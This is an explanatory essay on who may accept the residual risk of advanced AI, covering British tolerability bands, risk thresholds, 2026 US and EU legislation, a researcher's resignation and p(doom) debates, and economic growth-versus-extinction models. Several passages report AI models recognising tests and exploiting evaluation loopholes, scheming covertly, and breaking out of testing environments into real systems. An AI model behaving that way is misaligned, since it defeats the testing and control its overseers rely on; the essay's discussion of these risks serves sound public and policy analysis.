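# Public Debate and Societal Acceptance of Residual AI Risk

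## What residual risk is and why its acceptance became a public question

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The term comes from safety engineering, where it is used for reactors, machines and household products. It is now also applied to advanced AI, whose remaining risks range from bad advice to, according to some of its developers, human extinction. No known safeguard reduces that risk to zero, so if development continues, somebody is accepting what remains, whether or not anyone has announced a decision. For years, mostly specialists debated who should accept that risk and what standard they should use, but the debate became public in September 2026.

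### Hazard, risk, acceptance and tolerance

The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft product standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a blade, a reactor core, or an AI model that can write working attack code. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a hazard that nobody can reach carries little risk. *Safety aspects* defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Some risk always remains, and the guide warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard.

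Risk acceptance is a decision to go ahead despite a known residual risk, made by someone with the standing to make it. A company that releases a product without investigating its dangers has taken a risk but has not accepted it in this sense. If the company has investigated but the danger falls on strangers, its standing to accept the risk is still open to question.

ISO/IEC use "acceptable" and "tolerable" interchangeably, but Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, draws a distinction that is more helpful for AI. Its *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) defines accepting a risk as taking it "pretty well as it is". Lightning, for example, kills about one person in ten million each year, and people ignore the risk beyond taking a few simple precautions. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of a benefit, on the understanding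 that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further where they can. The document's main example is a nuclear power station.

The Health and Safety Executive observed that people want risks imposed by others held to very low levels compared with the risks they choose. A dam, for example, endangers the people who live near it, while much of the benefit goes to people further away, and nobody asked each neighbour for consent. Someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend faces about a 1 in 100 chance of death each year, but may reasonably object to a far smaller risk from a factory next door.

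With AI, these three things are easy to confuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, reports that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. Their use shows that they accept, or at least tolerate, an assistant that sometimes invents facts, but it is poor evidence that they accept the risk of a future system escaping human control. That risk falls equally on people who have never used a chatbot.

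### Why the risk does not go to zero

Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, cover a finite set of tasks and conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what they can leave out: the tools, users, permissions and incentives that shape behaviour in real use. A safeguard can therefore weaken without any change to the model, for example when a customer connects the model to software that the tests did not include. A test may also establish that a model can carry out an attack without establishing when, if ever, it would try.

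Models can also behave differently in tests than in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This weakens testing, the main instrument developers have, because a model may do well on a test because it recognises it as one. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in the summer of 2026 that models had broken out of testing environments and entered real computer systems.

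Even an effective safety method leaves some risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, which reported cutting the risk of scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own) from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but if a rate near 1% held over millions of runs, there would still be a great many cases.

Misuse is another residual risk, and it depends on what people other than the developer do. Users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a harder problem because their safeguards are easier to remove and the developer can't recall them.

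*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument about robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. It argues that nobody can make an AI system act fully in line with human values, because no authority represents every view, any list of values omits some or ranks them wrongly, values change over time, and nobody can encode them completely. Designers should therefore limit the harm that misalignment can cause, just as playground builders keep the heights low and the ground soft because children will fall.

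The argument is convincing for ordinary failures but less so for catastrophic ones. Disagreement about values does not show that a disaster nobody wants must keep some particular probability. The playground comparison is also comforting because a builder can lay soft ground to make a fall harmless. Extinction cannot be made harmless, so the only way to reduce the risk is to make it less likely.

Stopping would not bring the risk to zero either, because existing models would remain in circulation. A halt would also give up whatever good the next systems might have done, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised a world without poverty or disease, according to an essay carried by NDTV. Some researchers add that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. A developer that stops alone may also hand the lead to others. Anthropic used this argument in 2026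 when it dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made the same argument about countries, saying that China would carry on if the United States stopped.

The point about rivals is a serious argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a halt that every side can verify, which nobody has yet arranged. Governments also face a problem of timing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

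The EU AI Act's rule on risk management requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page as of July 2026. The residual risk must also be "judged to be acceptable", but the wording does not specify who makes that judgment.

For the most capable general-purpose models, companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice choose what level of risk is acceptable, but they commit to specifying acceptance criteria and using them to decide whether to go ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out these commitments. They follow the normal order in risk management, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as setting criteria before identifying and analysing risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this a real check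 because a company that has fixed its criteria beforehand cannot quietly loosen them as a release approaches.

### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and "gambling with our lives".

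Coxon's argument was narrower than the phrase suggests. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making that decision alone. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he called Anthropic's reasoning a "hubristic gamble". In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the race would make it do later.

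Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was more than 10%, and he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to TheWrap, he also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that concern tended to rise with seniority.

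None of this was new to people in the field, some of whom had given similar odds for years, but this time the audience was much larger. Coxon's post passed 150 million views (Fortune, 2026), while Jan Leike's comparable post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, was pressing for a ban on superintelligence, and a former Treasury minister in Britain asked for an international treaty.

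Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since Americans had already turned against data centres that year. He also cites the "availability cascade", a concept from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view count isn't evidence for or against the danger.

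Many people suspected that the warnings were marketing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion, and saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that other critics thought the companies wanted regulation that would favour the firms already in the lead. Coxon denied that it was a stunt and pointed out that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, but he did keep his stake in OpenAI.

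The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that researchers without company ties are about as worried as those inside, and that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before either company existed. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a sincere fear can also be convenient. The evidence weakens the suspicion about advertising more than the suspicion about regulation. The episode's value as publicity is also doubtful, since The Information judged in *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* that it might complicate the share sale.

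Some of the angriest readers took the statements as sincere and objected to how the companies decide, even though they doubted the prediction. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He still wanted Congress to consider acting, because he thought that people who keep building what they believe may be a weapon of mass destruction are reckless, whatever the true odds.

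### Ten percent, inside and outside the laboratory

Much of the shock came from the 10% figure, which AI researchers and the public understood differently. Researchers casually exchange such estimates, which they call "p(doom)". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 10% can be laboratory shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. The public heard a safety alarm. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe.

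Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, blames the people who give numerical estimates of AI existential risk for the confusion about what those numbers mean. Most people, including journalists, take a figure from an alignment lead as an expert estimate, but no field has a record of predicting such events. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Australia, called the percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo.

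Yet the size of the annual risk explains why outsiders reacted as they did. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is slightly more than 1% a year. That is about the solo climber's risk in the Health and Safety Executive's figures, and roughly 100,000 times the risk from lightning. But the climber chooses to take the risk, and no one else is put in danger. The insiders' reading isn't very reassuring either, since an aviation regulator would be unlikely to certify an aircraft if its engineers couldn't say whether the real figure was 1% or 30%.

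### Five views and four questions

People who agree that some risk will remain give five main answers about who may accept it. Some want regulators to set a limit, as they do for nuclear plants, and refuse anything that exceeds it. Others would accept the risk if the benefits are large enough. A third group would trust frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to decide because they know the systems best. Supporters of citizens' assemblies would have a random sample of the public hear the evidence, discuss it and decide. The most demanding view is that nobody may put others at grave risk without their consent.

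They disagree on four questions. Can anyone estimate the remaining risk well enough to accept or refuse it? How much risk from AI does the public tolerate? Do ordinary citizens judge technical risks well when given time and evidence? And if the danger reaches everyone, including people in other countries and people not yet born, who could consent for them?

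## The view that regulators should set a limit

The case for having regulators set the limit begins with a conflict of interest. A company that releases a risky AI model collects the revenue, while most of the harm, if it comes, falls on people who never dealt with the company. Even honest directors who fear the risk may therefore choose a laxer limit than those people would. A catastrophe might kill the directors too, but they and their shareholders receive the profits while billions of other people share the danger.

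*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the fullest version of this argument as applied to AI. A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. They argue that because a threshold measures harm to outsiders directly, it can align a company's conduct with society's concerns. Like the criteria in the EU's code of practice, it is also harder to loosen once set in advance. They think companies should experiment with such limits now, but they call regulators the most legitimate actors to define them.

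Senator Elizabeth Warren made a blunter version of the argument in December 2026, after her committee questioned the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that she called the company an example of why technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves.

Supporters can also point to the risk limits that public bodies already set for reactors, aircraft, ships and rocket launches. An aircraft maker, for example, does not set its own acceptable crash rate. These regulators chose their limits without first settling what a life is worth, and they published them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first issued its nuclear limits in 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Some people thought that discussing the risks would only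 provoke objections, but HSE replied that many people were already worried and ought to have an accurate account.

### The three British bands

HSE designed its scheme for nuclear power and extended it to industrial hazards in general in 2001, with *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The scheme sorts risks into three bands. HSE rules out an unacceptable risk whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. People treat a broadly acceptable risk as trivial in daily life, and HSE would not usually ask for further action on it. The tolerable band lies between these two, and there the operator must assess the risk properly, review it from time to time and keep it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

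The boundaries are levels of individual risk, the chance per year that a given source kills a given person. For members of the public, a risk above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Workers, who are paid and trained for the job, have a higher upper limit of 1 in 1,000.

ALARP is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose 1,000 people live beside a chemical works, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. Over 30 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.3. A new valve would halve that, preventing 0.15 deaths. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, so the valve's safety benefit is worth £150,000. A cost-benefit test would reject a valve that cost £200,000. Under ALARP the owner would probably have to buy it, because owners may refuse only if the cost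 is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

HSE built the scheme from three principles that other regulators have used separately. The upper limit is based on equity, the principle that everybody has a right to some minimum protection, however much others stand to gain. Below that limit, HSE gives more weight to costs and benefits. In every band, it also considers what good current technology can do. HSE combined the principles because each causes problems when used alone. For example, a cost-benefit test sets no upper limit on risk, and a rule that always demanded the best technology would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

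HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite" because most British industries do far better. In the late 1990s gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year, below even the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants bore an unfair share of the danger. Similarly, after four young people died canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government licensed commercial providers of adventure sports, although few people had ever died in such activities. HSE therefore describes its figures as guidelines to use with common sense.

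### Two American limits

The limit in US aviation is much lower and covers a much shorter period. According to Koessler and colleagues, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 100 million hours a year would experience a given failure of this kind about once every ten years.

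In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals defined relative to existing risks rather than as fixed numbers. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk that people living nearby already face of dying in other accidents, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If accidents kill about 1 American in 2,000 each year, the accident goal allows an added risk of roughly 1 in 2 million a year. The Commission uses the goals mainly to judge whether plants in general need new safety rules, not to decide individual cases.

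### What these limits would mean for AI

In a 2022 tournament, trained forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at close to 1%, and AI specialists put it at about 5%. If the chance is 1%, a given person's chance of dying in the catastrophe is a tenth of that, or 1 in 1,000. This averages about 4 in 100,000 per year over the 24 years from 2026.

Under the British limits for individual risk, this is tolerable because it is less than half the upper limit, though it is about 40 times the level considered broadly acceptable. If the chance is 5%, the same calculation gives about 2 in 10,000 per year, which is twice the upper limit and therefore unacceptable. The risk reaches the upper limit at a chance of 2.4% by 2050. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 1% a year is over 100 times that limit.

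Even in the 1% case, the operators would have to do a great deal to reduce the risk, because a tolerable risk must also be ALARP. A risk of 4 in 100,000 per year, across about 8.2 billion people, means about 340,000 expected deaths a year. At HSE's 2001 value for preventing a death, a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth about £34 billion a year. A British value is a crude guide for the whole world, but even a tenth of it would justify spending billions. The operators could be expected to spend more than a measure is worth, because they may reject it only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites where major accidents could happen, adds that this judgement should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once.

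Regulators use societal risk to measure the chance per year of a single event that kills at least a given number of people. Individual risk does not measure how many people die together. For a major industrial site, HSE considers an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

HSE gives no limit for an accident that kills 820 million people, a tenth of the world's population. One way to derive a limit is to reduce the permitted frequency by the same factor as the deaths increase. The limit would then be 1 in 50,000 per year for an accident that kills 500 people, and 1 in 80 billion per year for one that kills 820 million. A 1% chance by 2050 is about 1 in 2,400 per year, which is more than 30 million times this last limit.

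The two criteria give such different answers because only the societal criterion takes account of the number of people exposed. If everyone alive faced the maximum individual risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected toll would be 820,000 deaths a year, without any breach of the individual limit. The extended societal criterion allows an expected toll of one death per century from an accident of any given size (50 deaths multiplied by 1 in 5,000 is 0.01 deaths a year), whether the source threatens a housing estate or the planet.

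There is little basis for extending HSE's criterion from 50 deaths to 820 million, about 16 million times as many. HSE based the criterion on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Regulators already disagree widely about how often an accident that kills 1,000 people is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency is 1 in a million per year for moving dangerous substances in Britain, but 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Engineers also dispute how industry uses the ordinary criteria, and Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues say in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*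 that they are often misapplied.

A criterion for one chemical works may also be too strict for a technology with worldwide benefits. But someone who thinks losing a tenth of humanity at once is worse than losing the same number of people separately would want a stricter limit than simple proportion gives. The exact factor of 30 million therefore means little. Even if the extended limit were a million times too strict, the 1% case would still exceed the corrected limit by a factor of 30.

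In the British scheme too, a risk that passes the individual test can still be unacceptable, because HSE can also reject it for what the event would do to society. The individual test measures whether anyone bears more than a fair maximum, not whether a society should risk the lives of a tenth of its members.

### Limits designed for AI

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold rather than proposing to copy a nuclear limit. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act. It is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving workable help with a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm itself.

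They recommend starting with the risk threshold and working backwards. A regulator or company first decides, for example, how large an increase it would accept in the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon. Analysts then map the routes from a model's abilities to that outcome, including how many people would try and how well society could defend itself. They use the map to find the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and staff use it for everyday decisions because testing an ability is easier than estimating a risk.

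The effect of a limit depends on what it covers. A limit for the coming 12 months would suit a company's business year but would miss a weapons programme that takes longer. Frontier models are available worldwide, so the limit may need to count harm anywhere. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count only the risk that a model adds to existing risk. The risks allowed under separate limits can add up. The US space industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these limits with a single one of about 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. If regulators set separate limits for AI cyberattacks, AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, they would have to make each strict enough to keep the total acceptable.

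Regulators have mostly set risk limits by copying one another, which is why so many industries use 1 in 1,000,000. Others have looked at the risks people take in daily life, and a few have systematically weighed costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI may need the systematic approach because its possible benefits may have no equivalent elsewhere.

Experts broadly support limits but are less keen to leave governments to set them. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The table gives some of the average scores.

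| Statement, in brief | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods for estimating the risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Panels of government, industry, academia, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
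| Between the acceptable and unacceptable levels, ALARP should apply | 0.90 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically bar release | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents rejected leaving the matter to companies alone more strongly than anything else in the survey, which supports the opening argument about conflicts of interest. But they also leaned against governments acting alone, and preferred panels that include the companies. Support for the three British bands was fairly strong, but respondents split evenly on whether breaching a limit should automatically stop a release.

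The figures call for some caution because many respondents came from the expert network that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The survey also never asked directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were. Schuett had also co-written the proposal for AI risk thresholds.

### The objection that a number gives false precision

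Aviation engineers can test components and count failures over millions of flights, but AI has few past incidents to count, and its developers often cannot explain why a model fails. Much of the relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. A limit of 1 in 10,000 can make a guess look scientific. In the example above, the verdict changes somewhere between 1% and 5%, and nobody can reliably tell those figures apart. A company whose release depends on the estimate also has a strong incentive to find a low one.

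Koessler and colleagues accept most of this, and for now they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They reply that a company makes the judgement anyway when it releases a model, and that without a stated limit, outsiders cannot see or dispute the level of risk it chose. They also suggest ways to make convenient estimates harder to produce. Different assessors could each estimate one step towards a biological attack, such as acquiring the material or releasing it, without judging the total, and the regulator could check the result or make its own estimate.

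Defenders can add that a limit may be precise even when the risk estimate is not. The limit reflects how much risk society will tolerate, while uncertainty in the estimate affects what the developer must do. HSE demands stricter measures as uncertainty grows, particularly where the harm could be irreversible. On that approach, a developer that can only place the risk between 1% and 30% has not shown that it is below a limit of 2.4%, so the uncertainty counts against release.

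This is a good answer to the claim that limits are useless without exact estimates, but a weaker answer to the concern about gaming. Also, if a threshold merely informs the company's decision, the company regains the discretion that the limit was supposed to remove. One of the paper's suggestions would avoid this by requiring the company to notify the regulator when an estimate crosses the threshold. The regulator, which doesn't stand to profit from the release, could then judge whether to veto it.

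### What the law now requires

None of the main European or American laws on advanced AI sets a limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. They rely on general standards, on limits that companies write for themselves, or on the size of the harm alone.

In Europe, the debate has been about how far companies must reduce risk. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce risks "as far as possible". The legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued in 2023 that a narrow reading of this requirement would be unworkable, because there is nearly always another precaution to take and a provider that took them all might never sell anything. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits. Opponents worry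 that a "reasonable" standard allows a company to weigh its own expenses against other people's safety and rights.

The final wording of Article 9, "technically feasible", does not mention cost, so taken alone it resembles a rule that risks must be reduced whatever the expense. But the article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. Reasonableness therefore helps decide which risks count, even though the rule on how far to reduce them does not mention it. Somebody must still judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, and neither provision gives a figure for that.

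Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies write their acceptance criteria as tiers of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do. They include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and they must also allow a safety margin. Each company drafts its own framework, which the EU's AI Office can examine. This is closer to supervised capability thresholds than to a limit set by a regulator.

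American states have focused on large disasters. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all the American bills it compared used thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion, while the EU also counts harms such as violations of rights. The figure of 50 deaths happens to match HSE's criterion for industrial sites, but HSE also sets a maximum frequency, which California does not. California's threshold determines which risks a company must plan for and report on, and the company decides how much risk to accept. A 2026 Illinois law adds audits, but according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework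 is good enough.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closer than any other bill in Congress to setting a legal standard of acceptable risk. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It treats safeguards as sufficient if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Licensed auditors, independent of the industry, would assess the largest developers against that standard. A Commerce Department official would license the auditors and would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified fell short, unless the auditor had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

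This would take much of the judgement away from companies, but it sets no upper limit on risk. A model with a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity could pass if the expected benefits were large enough. HSE's unacceptable band is meant to prevent such trade-offs. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit and incident-reporting duties, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a document Trahan issued in November would leave more protective state laws in force.

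Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, uses the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion, but to limit when the government could block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above those levels from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order to block a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one.

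Safety advocates objected that this made a dangerous model harder to stop. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, pointed out that officials would also have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. British industrial safety practice supports his complaint, since it requires an operator to be able to show that it has reduced a risk far enough, while the draft would require the government to show that disaster was close. An AI system that might escape control in three years could be far above any tolerable level of risk without being an imminent danger.

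There is a reasonable defence of the high bar. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but noted that a president who disliked a company could abuse a broad emergency power. Anthropic had some grounds for that fear, since Washington had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft lacked some of what the company wanted, and was meant to let Commerce ask a court to block models with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law.

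By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a federal law of this kind. An executive order in June created a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before release. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, complained that the administration was classifying the details. If so, any limit it applies would lack the openness that HSE thought the public was owed. In September the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, but AP describes its measures as largely voluntary. Senate talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

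Proposals have since become stricter. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would let the government block unsafe models and require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, in effect a limit of zero for that technology. Democrats will control Congress from January, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models. But the law firm warns that divided government makes the rules' scope and timing uncertain, and Trump has so far encouraged the industry to regulate itself.

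## The view that benefits can justify the remaining risk

The FRONTIER Act would permit a model if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Supporters of that test can argue that societies already treat other useful technologies this way. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, but hardly anyone proposes banning cars. Surgery and vaccines kill a few people who would otherwise have lived, but they save far more. A society that refused all risk would have none of these things and would be poorer and sicker.

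Delay also leads to deaths, though nobody can name the victims. About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). If advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, each year's delay would result in about 6 million deaths, and no regulator would be blamed for them. According to *Risk within Reason*, a critique of how society manages danger, people give too much weight to harms from action and too little to harms from inaction. They also overreact to frontier technologies, whose dangers are hard to estimate. Some risk assessments are so cautious, according to Econlib, that they protect an imaginary person who lives within 200 metres of an industrial plant for 70 years and never goes indoors.

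None of this shows that AI's benefits are large enough to justify the remaining risk. Showing that would require working out how much risk a given benefit can justify.

### Reading acceptable risk from behaviour

In 1969 the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, argued that society had already found acceptable balances between risk and benefit by trial and error. If people have lived with a technology for decades and corrected its worst dangers, the deaths that still occur show roughly how much risk they will tolerate for its benefits. Economists call this method revealed preferences. Starr estimated the risk of death and the dollar benefit per person for activities such as driving, flying and using electricity, then plotted one against the other.

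*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes three patterns that Starr reported. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so a technology that was twice as useful could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. The public also seemed to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

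The first two patterns have opposite implications for AI. A huge benefit, cubed, would justify a great deal of risk, but involuntary exposure would justify less, and most of the people exposed did not volunteer. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that Starr proposed a ceiling of 1 death per 10,000 people per year for nuclear power. The British regulator later chose the same figure as its upper limit for the public.

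Otway and Cohen refitted Starr's data and did not find his cube law. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones, where they had only three usable points. Starr had also found a cube law in miners' wages, but the relationship became linear once Otway and Cohen subtracted the basic pay a miner would earn without any danger. Starr's estimates of benefit were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year, while another reasonable method gave $100. Otway and Cohen agreed that choice and control matter to people, but they considered Starr's factor of 1,000 between acceptable voluntary and involuntary risks speculative.

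Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough*, tested the idea behind the method by asking people directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants thought that most of the existing risks were too high, and they saw little relation between the existing risks and the benefits. But they were willing to accept more risk from activities and technologies that they thought had greater benefits.

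The 76 civic-minded volunteers are not representative of the public, but the result shows a gap in Starr's reasoning. People can take a risk without approving of it, as when someone drives on a dangerous road because there is no bus. Starr's method is even less useful for judging extinction risk, because it relies on trial and error, and nobody would survive to learn from the error.

### Growth against extinction

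Economists can also calculate directly what the gains would be worth to the people who might die. The best-known attempt is *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023). Jones assumes that everyone shares equally in the gains and the danger, and he adds up their expected welfare, counting death as zero. He values a year of life at about $250,000, based on the sums Americans accept for taking small risks to their lives. That is roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000.

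In his first version, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss from running the AI for one more year equals 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so society should run it. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should switch the AI off when it is worth ten times a year's consumption.

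How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a value of 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Society would then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a value of 2, it would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on at either value.

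A single decision to launch needs only a simple rule. Let V0 be the value of life without AI, V1 its value if the launch succeeds, and p the chance that everyone dies. Launching is worth (1 − p) × V1, because the other outcome counts as zero. This exceeds V0 only if

p < 1 − V0/V1.

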